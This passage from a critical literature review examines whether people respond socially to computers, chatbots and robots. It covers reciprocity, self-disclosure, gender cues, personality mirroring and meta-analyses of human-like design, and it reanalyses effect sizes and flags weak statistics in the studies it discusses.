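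The published statistics are a problem, however. Fogg and Nass report a t of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people per group, that implies a d of about 4.7, which would mean almost no overlap between the groups. Behavioural experiments almost never produce effects that large. Most of the reported values would make more sense as F statistics, which equal t squared when two groups are compared. If that is what they are, d would be about 1.2, which is still very large and comes from a small sample. The tests of whether the effect of help depended on the computer also have degrees of freedom that don't fit a design with four groups. The averages may well be right, but the reported significance levels aren't reliable enough to build on without the original data.

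Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried to reproduce part of the result with psychology students at the University of Utah. The students ranked items for surviving in a desert, and a computer offered to look up more about them. The helpful version appeared to search 647 entries for 22 seconds and returned relevant facts. The unhelpful version stopped after 89 entries and returned trivia, such as the poor sales of early flashlights. The students then ranked colours for the computer for as long as they wished. How much they did had no significant relationship with how helpful the computer had been. Among students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did less for it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were treating it as a person.

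With 54 students in the analysis, the experiment would nearly always have detected an effect size of 1.2, but it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium one. Nobody switched to a different computer, so the students may have been helping the researchers rather than the computer, since the researchers had told them that their participation would improve the software. Gerritsen and colleagues also excluded seven people who did far more rankings than the rest. If most of them had used the helpful computer, excluding them would have removed the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

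People also reciprocate influence by giving more weight to the opinion of someone who has listened to theirs. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) tested this with 50 people who estimated lengths on a touchscreen. Half believed their partner was iCub, a child-like humanoid robot that had greeted them beforehand, and half believed it was a computer. The same algorithm produced the partner's answers in both groups. On some turns, participants saw the partner's estimate and could move their own towards it. On others, the partner made the final decision, moving either a long way towards the participant's estimate or hardly at all.

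At first, participants moved 35% of the way towards the robot and 26% of the way towards the computer, so believing that the partner was a robot did increase its influence. In a similar experiment, people followed supposedly human partners more when those partners had followed them, but neither group in Zonca's experiment did this. If anything, both groups followed the more responsive partner slightly less, perhaps because they took its flexibility as a sign of uncertainty.

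Zonca and colleagues nonetheless see some social behaviour towards the robot. When it deferred to participants, their own first estimates became less accurate and drifted away from the robot's, which suggests that they had lost confidence in it. Yet in their final answers, which they believed the robot could see, they moved towards its estimates as much as before. The researchers suggest that participants were unwilling to let the robot know that they no longer trusted it. This is possible, but it means inferring a motive from the lack of a drop in how far they moved. A better test came at the end, when participants knew that no further turns would follow. They moved less towards the robot, as one would expect if they had been hiding their distrust, but the difference from the computer group was not reliable.

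These experiments give little reason to expect that people will work harder for an AI system because it has helped them. They may still rely on it more because it is useful, as they would on any good tool.

### Self-disclosure

People often reveal something personal after someone else has done so, and new acquaintances usually discuss small matters before intimate ones. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested both patterns with computers that asked consumers for personal information. To reciprocate, a computer could share facts about itself before asking a question. Both reciprocity and the order of the questions affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange with a computer also affected how people behaved in later interactions.

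The result supports the weak claim, because a pattern from human conversation appeared with a machine. But an opening disclosure also shows people what kind of answer the questioner wants and how long it should be. A sample answer printed on a paper form might do the same. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to give some people an equally personal example that did not come from the computer.

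Moon's finding is often confused with the finding from survey research that people tell a computer things, such as drug use, that they would hide from an interviewer. The usual explanation is that a computer can't disapprove of them. That explanation counts against the strong claim, because people who responded to a computer as they do to an interviewer would hide the same things from both.

Moon's finding compares a machine that discloses something with one that doesn't, while the survey finding compares a machine with a person. Suppose people admit three embarrassing facts to an interviewer, four to a plain computer, and four and a half to a computer that first discloses something about itself. Both findings would hold, but only the difference between the two computers would be reciprocity. So the fact that many people confide in chatbots is not evidence of reciprocity. Cheng and colleagues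 cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with AI instead of with people, but those teenagers may simply want to talk without being judged or having their secrets repeated.

A small chatbot experiment seems to contradict the survey finding. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that Warren-Smith, Laban, Pacheco and Cross had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. However, they rated D12 slightly friendlier and expressed more emotion to it.

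Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. Laban infers that the introduction alone was enough to produce a more social response. But participants may equally have played along, since everyone met both chatbots and could see what the researchers were comparing. With only 22 people and mixed results, the experiment is weak evidence. It also doesn't really conflict with the survey finding, because the questions were about health, work, social life and personal goals, and the main measure was the number of words. A long answer about work may not reveal anything sensitive, such as how much someone drinks.

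Larger pooled comparisons of disclosure to machines and to people require the same care over what researchers asked and how they counted the answers. A clinic that wants honest answers about drinking has good evidence for using a computer instead of an interviewer. There is much less evidence that users will disclose more about themselves to a companion chatbot if it talks about itself.

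## Team membership, gender and personality

People respond to behavior such as praise, help and self-disclosure, which a computer can imitate. They also respond to what someone appears to be, such as a teammate, a woman or an extrovert, sometimes before that person has done anything. CASA researchers tested whether people respond in the same way to what a machine appears to be. The answer matters to companies because they can change an assistant's voice, name and manner without changing what it can do.

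### Team membership

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, drew on research on two things that make people feel like a team. One is a shared label, such as a team name, and the other is interdependence, where one member's result depends on how the others do. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on every item with a computer and ranked the items again.

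Half the students worked on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", while the other half each worked as a "blue individual" with a "green computer". Separately, the experimenters told half of all the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. The computer presented the same arguments to everyone. A formula derived its rankings from the student's own, so that every student faced an equally large disagreement. For example, an item the student ranked second came fifth on the computer's list.

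The team label had no detectable effect on anything. Interdependence affected all seven measures. Students who shared the computer's evaluation felt more like a team, considered its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its own. The published statistic for the rankings is an F of 10.80, which equals a t of 3.29. With 28 students on each side, that gives

d = 3.29 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.9

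with a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way.

Nass and colleagues concluded that people form teams with computers and then behave as they do in human teams. The change in rankings is a strength because it shows an effect on behaviour as well as opinions. But a shared evaluation also gives students a practical reason to take the computer's answers seriously, as they would with a reference book they had to rely on in an exam. Some students may also have been repeating what they had heard when they said on the questionnaire that they had worked together with the computer, because the experimenter had tied their results to it shortly before.

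The label's lack of effect is some evidence against the strong claim. Nass and colleagues cite an experiment in which badges and a named room were enough to make people more open to messages from human teammates. They suggest that a label may work only if it makes people feel interdependent, but the blue label added nothing even for students who already shared an evaluation with the computer. They also argue that the small sample can't explain this result, because every F for the label was below 1. That argument is too confident, because in a sample of this size a medium effect would produce an F below 1 on any one measure about a fifth of the time.

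Later tests, including Chiasson's, have not settled the matter. In *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, participants divided tokens among people and artificial agents, only some of whom were in their own group. On average, they gave the agents about as much as the people, with no significant difference (p = 0.18), although the pattern varied with the group and the type of allocation. Equal treatment is informative only if participants knew which players were artificial, but participants also rated how human the players seemed, which suggests that some may not have known.

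### Gender

In 1997 Nass, Moon and Nancy Green tested whether a male or female voice is enough to make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer. Participants thought, for example, that a female-voiced computer taught them more about love and relationships, and less about technical subjects, than a male-voiced one did. Baxter, McDonnell and McLoughlin (2018), in *Impact of Chatbot Gender on User's Stereotypical Perception and Satisfaction*, call the experiment seminal and report its conclusion that minimal cues can trigger a deeply ingrained habit of stereotyping.

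These were ratings, however, and a stereotype that appears in ratings may not appear in behaviour. If two computers teach the same material and differ only in voice, a participant who has to score them has little besides the voice to base the scores on. The same person might still learn equally well from both and be as likely to choose one as the other for the next lesson.

Studies of robots and on-screen characters have often found that gender matters little. Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020) found that people's trust in a robot depended more on how competent they thought it was at a job than on its gender. Grassini et al. (2026) describe evidence that people trust male, female and gender-neutral robots about equally to do a job well, but also cite work in which gender affected how reliable and competent a robot seemed. In *Manipulation of Non-verbal Interaction* (Cowell and Stanney,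 2005), users preferred on-screen characters that looked young and shared their ethnicity, but had no significant preference for either gender.

These findings don't directly contradict the 1997 result. Somebody can associate a female voice with the topic of relationships and still trust male and female robots equally. The cue may also fail to convey a gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite research in which some users regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else. Researchers who find no effect of a female voice therefore need to check whether participants thought of the machine as female.

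Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, avoided the problem by stating the gender outright, and they measured choices instead of opinions. Their 402 participants in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A label described each partner as a human or an AI bot and gave the partner's gender, but the partner's moves were actually random. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

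| Partner's gender | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants cooperated with female AI more often than with male AI, by 15 percentage points. Each figure is based on about 400 decisions, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The gap for supposed humans was 23 points, so the effect of gender was about two-thirds as large for AI. A smaller effect for AI would be expected under the weak claim, but the difference between the two gaps is only 1.7 times its standard error, so the effect may be the same for both.

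Participants' predictions of what their partner would do help explain why they defected. Someone who expects the partner to defect may only be protecting themselves, while someone who expects cooperation and defects anyway is exploiting the partner. Exploitation accounted for 30% of defections against supposed humans and 41% against AI. It was most common against female AI, which participants tended to expect to cooperate. The same stereotype therefore led some people to cooperate with a female bot and others to exploit it. The greater willingness to exploit AI also counts against the strong claim, even though participants cooperated at similar rates overall, 51% with supposed humans and 48% with AI.

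The direction of the gender effect fits what happens between people. *Social overshadowing* reports three experiments without AI in which participants said how likely they were to cooperate with male and female partners. The average was higher for female partners each time, by 4 to 5 points on the researchers' scale. This gap is much smaller than the one between supposed humans in the British experiment, although that experiment measured choices rather than stated likelihoods.

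The gap may be larger partly because participants met partners with several different labels over successive rounds. They could easily see that the researchers were interested in gender, and some may have responded to that. Players may also have used the label to infer how a bot was programmed. They might reasonably guess that whoever built a "female" bot had made it more cooperative, which requires a belief about designers but no social response to the bot. Giving each participant only one partner would deal with the first problem. To deal with the second, the researchers could tell participants that all the bots run the same program and see whether the gap remains.

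### Similar and opposite personalities

In the 1995 experiment by Nass and colleagues, people preferred a text-based computer whose dominant or submissive style matched their own. Nass and Kwan Min Lee (2001) found the same preference with synthesised voices that sounded extroverted or introverted. But Katherine Isbister and Nass (2000) found that participants preferred an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own rather than matched it.

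Both findings have precedents among people, since friends often have similar temperaments but a talkative person may also enjoy a good listener. This is a problem for CASA because, if research on people supports both similarity and complementarity, a preference in either direction will seem to confirm the theory. If there is no preference, a defender can still say the machine gave too few social cues.

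Suppose a shop is deciding whether an assistant for extroverted customers should be lively or quiet. The experiment with voices favours a lively one, but the experiment with a character favours a quiet one. Perhaps people prefer a voice that reads to them to be like them and a character they work with to be different, but that is an explanation after the fact. To be useful, the theory would have to predict correctly, in a new case, which personality suits a given kind of machine and task.

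### Chatbots that mirror their users

Language models make such tests easier, because a researcher can give a chatbot almost any personality by describing it in the instructions. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 100 people each. Every participant had a short written conversation with each of two chatbots, called Pat and Alex, and knew that both were artificial. The researchers then used six statements, scored from −2 to +2, to measure affiliation, meaning how close people felt to each chatbot.

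In the first experiment, one chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The 89 participants in the analysis generally preferred the calm chatbot, with an average score of 0.61 compared with −0.20 for the anxious one (d = 0.62). But more anxious participants felt closer to the anxious chatbot, with a correlation of 0.30. Anxiety made no reliable difference to how they felt about the calm one. The correlation compares participants with each other, so it doesn't establish that anxious people liked the anxious chatbot better than the calm one.

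The most important test is whether anxiety predicted the difference between a participant's two scores. The published correlation is 0.22, but the p-value and effect size printed beside it (0.009 and 0.57) correspond to a correlation of about 0.27. The result is significant with either value.

The second experiment, with 97 people in the analysis, compared an extroverted chatbot with an introverted one. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted chatbot than introverts did (a correlation of 0.28). Similarity alone would predict that introverts also felt closer to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did, but that correlation was only 0.02. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a brief chat. This is plausible, but each of the first two experiments still showed only half of the predicted pattern.

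The third experiment is the strongest, partly because the researchers had registered their main hypothesis and analysis beforehand. All 100 participants first completed a personality questionnaire. One chatbot then imitated their own profile across five traits, and the other imitated its exact opposite. Participants felt closer to the one that mirrored them, with a d of 0.57 and a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.78, and 64% of them gave it the higher score. They also wrote fewer negative messages to it (d = 0.51) and slightly more positive ones (d = 0.28). (These values of d divide by the spread in each person's difference between the two chatbots, so they aren't directly comparable with values from experiments that used separate groups.)

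However, people tend to describe themselves as fairly agreeable and emotionally stable, so the reversed chatbot was often disagreeable and anxious. The mirroring chatbot wrote many more positive messages than the reversed one (d = 1). Participants may have preferred the mirroring chatbot because it was nicer, and written more warmly to it because it wrote warmly to them. In the first experiment, the general preference for the calm and cheerful chatbot was unrelated to similarity and about as large (0.62) as the effect of mirroring in the third (0.57).

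An exploratory analysis also suggests this, because agreeable participants had the strongest preference for the chatbot that mirrored them. Agreeable people may value similarity more, but their opposite was also the most disagreeable. A better control would be a chatbot that imitates another participant rather than the participant's opposite. Every personality would then appear equally often as a match and as a mismatch, so a preference for matches could not come from some personalities being more pleasant than others.

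The outcome scale adds to the uncertainty because two of its six statements ask whether the chatbot was similar to the participant or different from them. A participant who notices that a chatbot shares their personality will score higher on both, even if they like it no better. If mirroring shifted only those two answers, by one point each, the overall score would rise by a third of a point. In the second experiment, the effect was mainly in these feelings of similarity and difference. In the third, participants were also more willing to chat with the mirroring version again, which is closer to a real preference. Scores on the scale correlated strongly with an established measure of connection in conversation (0.89 among 51 people), but nobody had to choose a chatbot or spend more time with one.

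The instructions to participants also weaken the claim that people responded socially despite knowing they faced a machine. The researchers told them the conversations were meant to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Participants who then judged Pat and Alex as personalities were doing what the researchers had asked. Without that instruction, the same ratings would be better evidence for the mindless account. Since nobody talked to a human Pat or Alex, the experiments also can't show whether similarity matters as much with a chatbot as with a person.

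Of the three responses, the response to gender has the best independent support. The main evidence comes from outside Nass's group, is based on people's choices, includes a comparison with supposed humans and has the largest sample. It supports predictions about whether people will cooperate with an AI whose gender is explicit, but not about how much they will trust it to do a job. Gender often seems to make little difference to that trust.

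## Whether human-like features increase social responses

The most direct test of the weak claim is to give one version of a machine more social cues than another and keep everything else the same. For example, only one version of a robot might look at the user, or only one version of a chatbot might make small talk. Pooled results from these experiments mostly support the weak claim, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers measure. Added cues fairly reliably make a machine seem more human, but they have much less effect on whether people trust it or use it.

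### Pooled results

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, Xu, Chen and You (2023) ran two meta-analyses of experiments published up to May 2020, one on trust and one on social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. They counted chatbots, voice assistants and virtual characters as robots, along with physical machines. If an experiment had several versions of a machine, they compared the most human-like with the most machine-like.

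The table converts their pooled correlations to d, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Some experiments reported only that a result was not significant. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure includes those results as zero and the higher figure excludes them.

| Social cue | Effect on social presence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 0.35 to 0.37 (25) | 0.28 to 0.35 (44) |
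| Appearance | 0.13 to 0.16 (4) | 0.21 to 0.24 (13) |
| Voice | 0.32 (7) | 0.26 (8) |
| Language | 0.24 (5) | 0.46 (7) |
| Movement | 0.49 to 0.62 (4) | 0.41 to 0.65 (8) |
| Face or gaze | 1.92 (1) | 0.35 to 0.58 (6) |
| Other, such as touch | 1.00 (4) | 0.16 to 0.71 (2) |

The overall effects are modest, but they go in the direction the weak claim predicts.

Xu and colleagues emphasise faces and movement as the most powerful cues, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The very large effect of faces on presence comes from one experiment, in which 24 people saw a robot arm with or without gaze. Gaze had no significant effect on trust in the same experiment. Three of the four comparisons of movement and presence also come from work on that arm. The fourth, with 110 people and a different robot, found almost no effect (0.07), and the 95% interval for all four combined includes zero. Xu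 and colleagues warn that the result for faces needs more studies.

About 86% of the variation between results for presence reflected real differences rather than chance (a measure called I²), compared with 42% to 47% for trust. The effect on trust was larger when a robot was physically in the room and smaller among university students. Year of publication made no reliable difference to either outcome, so the results don't support the idea that social responses fade as machines become familiar. However, the most recent experiments are from 2020.

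To check for publication bias, Xu and colleagues calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to make the pooled effect non-significant. They got 4,066, far above the usual threshold, and concluded there was no bias. But this check only tests whether an effect exists. A real effect of 0.2 could easily pass it even if selective publication had inflated the estimate to 0.4.

Comparing the listed experiments by sample size is a more useful check. For presence, the ten comparisons with more than 100 people have a weighted average d of about 0.2, and the fifteen smaller ones average about 0.7. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but some of the small studies also used stronger cues, such as touching a robot's warm skin, so bias may not be the whole explanation. For trust, large and small studies both average about 0.3. A designer should therefore expect a typical cue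 to have an effect of about 0.2 or 0.3, well below the larger figures in the table.

Not every comparison tests human-likeness. One of the seven on language and trust compared a robot that made mistakes with one that made none, which doesn't isolate human-likeness because people would also trust a calculator more if it made no errors. Leaving out this comparison lowers the pooled effect of language only slightly, from 0.46 to about 0.42. In the same robot study, warm language had less than half the effect of avoiding errors.

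Two other meta-analyses, both summarised in *Talking body*, also found positive effects. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 people and found a medium positive effect of human-like design, both overall and on trust. The other covered 108 samples with about 11,000 people and found that human-likeness increased trust in robots, chatbots and other AI used in customer service. The effect in Roesler's analysis may be larger than in Xu's partly because Xu's included many machines that exist only on a screen or as a voice.

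### Ratings and behaviour

In 2007 Nick Yee, Jeremy Bailenson and Kathryn Rickertsen published a meta-analysis of experiments that added human-like faces to computer interfaces, and found that the faces had larger effects on questionnaire answers than on behaviour. If that gap is general, most of the literature overstates how much social cues matter in practice, because it relies on questionnaires. Xu and colleagues excluded five articles for measuring trust through behaviour, such as how people divided resources. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of trust in human-like agents, found that most studies used subjective measures and that few involved much real-time interaction.

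More recent meta-analyses cover chatbots. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) pooled research on text-based agents in general. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments, with 4,525 people in total, on chatbots that discuss health. It analysed people's opinions of the chatbots separately from their use of them. Each experiment compared a chatbot that showed some conversational skill, such as empathy, humour or small talk, with one that showed less or none.

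| Outcome | Pooled effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood or feeling supported | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

People liked the more skilled chatbots better and felt better after talking to them, but the effect on use was about a quarter as large and not significant. The difference between the effects on opinion and use is 0.34, roughly two and a half times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2007 pattern for faces on a screen therefore seems to hold for conversation too.

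In this analysis, "use" includes both behaviour, such as how much people disclosed to the chatbot, and stated intentions to use it again. Only five studies in the wider review measured health outcomes, and most of those outcomes were also intentions, such as planning to cook a recommended recipe. A cleaner comparison would probably need to record what people did over weeks and use the same chatbot in both conditions.

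Human-like features can also be expected to change ratings more than behaviour. When people rate a chatbot's warmth just after talking to a warm one, they are rating the very thing the researchers changed. Whether they come back next week depends on many other things, such as whether they still need help, so a cue can have a real effect on behaviour that is small compared with everything else. Human-like features do sometimes change behaviour, though. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that made eye contact put people under moral pressure and was better at getting them to donate.

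### One chatbot in ten countries

Most of these experiments used small Western samples and machines much less fluent than a modern language model. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. In this study, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted four to five minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food.

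In the first study, 1,100 people used an ordinary version of the chatbot, and about 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. Average ratings were higher in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil (3.98 out of 5) than in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). People who already used AI a lot gave similar ratings to people who didn't.

Participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common topics were the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Only 9% mentioned intelligence and 6% mentioned empathy. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, yet 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when given a scale to rate it.

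The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and the two people who checked a sample of its work often disagreed with each other. But the gap between 75% and 0.5% is so large that it doesn't depend on precise coding. It suggests that a questionnaire can lead people to make judgements they would not otherwise have made, which is a problem for any study that uses such ratings to measure how socially people respond. It also fits the mindless account, since people were reacting to how the conversation went and hardly seem to have considered whether anyone was there.

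In the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined cues about presentation and sociability. The human-like versions had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied the speed and length of their replies, while the machine-like versions had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable versions were warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts.

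Each set of cues raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect is a d of about 0.3, close to the pooled effect on social presence in Xu's analysis. Most other ratings of human qualities rose too, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not.

Making the chatbot more human-like did not measurably increase people's trust in it. Participants played a game in which they received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot could return any number of them. People sent about as much to the most machine-like version as to the most human-like one (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect much above 0.1 in either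 direction. How much participants said they trusted the chatbot didn't change reliably either.

This result complicates the idea of a gap between ratings and behaviour, because neither trust ratings nor behaviour in the trust game changed, yet people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the most machine-like one (d = 0.25). In this experiment, the human-like cues seem to have affected outcomes closely related to them, but not more distant ones. A chattier chatbot seems more human and gets more messages in return, but neither effect gives people a reason to trust it with their money.

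Even the extra messages people sent to the sociable chatbot may not show that they treated it as a person. The chatbot asked follow-up questions, which call for an answer, and it also wrote more, which may have encouraged people to do the same. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe this as a loop in which each side's replies lengthen the other's.

Participants in the trust game had little reason to expect anything back from either version of the AI, because the researchers had told them it was trying to maximise its own points. The game also measures trust in a partner's goodwill rather than belief that its information is correct. People might ignore a friendly manner when they divide points and still be less likely to check a friendly chatbot's medical advice. The experiment is good evidence that a human-like style doesn't create general trust during a short, casual chat, but it doesn't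 show whether that style makes people less likely to check medical advice.

### How far culture matters

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go further and conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and people also reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version that was presented as human-like but not made more sociable had the opposite effects. The researchers suggest that Japanese participants, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may have been quicker to notice something inauthentic.

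The results for individual countries are weak evidence. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, enough to detect effects of about 0.4 or more, and the effects in the full sample were smaller than that. The researchers also examined six outcomes for three versions in six countries. Of those 108 comparisons, about five would be significant by chance even if no version had any effect. The increase in human-likeness itself was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, but that alone doesn't show that the countries differ. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, although they state the conclusion about culture in their abstract without that qualification.

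The differences between countries in the first study are better supported because they rest on 500 or 600 people on each side. They show that the same chatbot seems more human to people in some countries than in others, but not that the effect of adding cues differs between countries.

### When trust does increase

Other recent experiments have found that people trust warmer chatbots more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding how the user sees things) both predicted how human-like the chatbots seemed, how much people trusted them and how close people felt to them. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. The effects on human-likeness and closeness were stronger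 for personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones.

The subject of conversation may partly explain the disagreement with the ten-country experiments, where people mostly talked about everyday matters. Another difference is that each of Kadambi's participants had about 17 or more interactions, which made it easier for them to see what the researchers were varying. None of the reported outcomes was a behaviour.

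In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), Reani, He and Bao gave 1,256 people investment advice from a chatbot, with some versions more human-like than others. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, and those who trusted it more saw less risk in following its advice. This held for people who knew little about finance, but those who knew a lot tended to see more risk when they saw the chatbot as more human-like.

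Reani and colleagues tested a model that starts from how human-like the chatbot seemed to each person, which they could not assign at random. Someone who already likes and trusts a chatbot may rate it as more human for that reason, so the study doesn't establish that friendly design makes novices careless with money, which would matter a great deal if true. They measured perception rather than design because two people can see the same screen and experience it differently. That is reasonable, but it gives up random assignment, the main advantage of an experiment. The results in the systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* also differ by whether studies varied design or measured perception. Experiments that varied human-like qualities often found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions, while a study of people who already used a voice assistant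 found that those who saw it as more human-like also believed more in its integrity.

### A repeated chatbot experiment

Few researchers have repeated an earlier test of social cues in chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on brand chatbots. The cue was a "conversational human voice", a personal, informal writing style. As in the original, the informal style increased the chatbot's social presence, which in turn improved people's opinion of the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The informal style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed, and it made no difference whether people already knew the brand.

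This result is better for the weak claim than the failed replication of the politeness experiment, since the main effect appeared again. The effect may be smaller because people now expect chatbots to write informally, so the style no longer stands out, or because the first estimates were too high, as first estimates often are. The new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would mean that the older literature overstates the effect the same cue would have today.

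### The uncanny valley

Adding human-like cues to a machine may not always strengthen people's social response to it. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human, when people find them eerie. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley.

*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 people, found that between low and medium human-likeness, people liked the more human-like robots better, as the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts. It could not test the hypothesis's other prediction, that liking drops when robots look almost human, because hardly any of the robots were human-like enough. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the median rating was 2.6 and the highest 4.1. Differences between robot models accounted for about 20% of the variation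 in how human-like the robots seemed but only 4% of the variation in how much people liked them, so it is evidently much easier to make a robot look more human than to make it more likeable.

Cues can also work against each other at lower levels of human-likeness. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Gong and Nass (2007) in which people were less willing to disclose private information to an on-screen character that had a human voice and a machine-like face, or a machine-like voice and a human face. They trusted a machine-like face more when it had a machine-like voice. In another early experiment, people felt a stronger sense of social presence with a plain text box than with a stick figure. Adding a human voice to an otherwise mechanical product could therefore make people respond to it less socially.

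## Responses to machines compared with responses to people

Testing the strong claim requires studies in which some participants deal with a machine and others with a person who behaves the same way. Experiments that compare two versions of a machine can't show how closely people's responses to a machine match their responses to a person.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, collected studies comparing how people respond to machines and to other people. They kept 162 studies from 11,456 search results and could pool 146 of them, which supplied 468 effect sizes. They sorted the results into 23 kinds of response and averaged each separately. People treated machines worse than they treated other people in some respects and about equally in others, so whether people treat machines like people depends on which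 response one wants to predict.

### How the studies matched machines and people

A study qualified only if participants dealt with a single partner that they believed to be either a machine or a human. The task, the partner's role and the quality of its performance had to be the same in both cases, and only voice and appearance could differ. Studies in which people only judged a text or picture labelled "AI" or "human" did not count.

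In one study that qualified, participants gave an improvised speech and received feedback from a robot or a human evaluator. Both evaluators followed the same script of praise and constructive criticism, the human had practised delivering it at the robot's pace, and the two were the same height. Kinder feedback therefore can't explain any preference for the human.

As with Aharoni and Fridlund's recorded interviewer, this control leaves out much of what a real person would do. In some other studies, the "human" was really a program or existed only in a written description. The review therefore estimates the effect of a partner being a machine when the partner's behaviour stays the same. It doesn't estimate the effect of replacing a hotel's receptionists with robots, which would also behave differently.

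### Giving, guilt and responsibility

The table shows the main results. Negative numbers mean that people responded less strongly or less favourably to machines. The last column gives I², which measures heterogeneity.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 | 22% |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 | 0% |
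| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally (agency) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 | 95% |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 | 82% |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 | 78% |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 | 88% |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 | 68% |
| Trust in ratings | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 | 77% |
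| Trust in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 | 61% |
| Social alignment, such as taking advice or matching movements | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 | 33% |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 | 45% |
| Choices in strategic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 | 32% |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 | 95% |
| Finding the interaction natural | −0.37 | −1.24 to 0.50 | 5 | 97% |

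The result for prosocial behaviour is the clearest evidence against the strong claim. A g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen person who faced a human would behave more prosocially than a randomly chosen person who faced a machine about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner made no difference. Heterogeneity is low, so the studies largely agree. They include dictator games, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division, and joint tasks in which participants could adapt to their partner's point of view.

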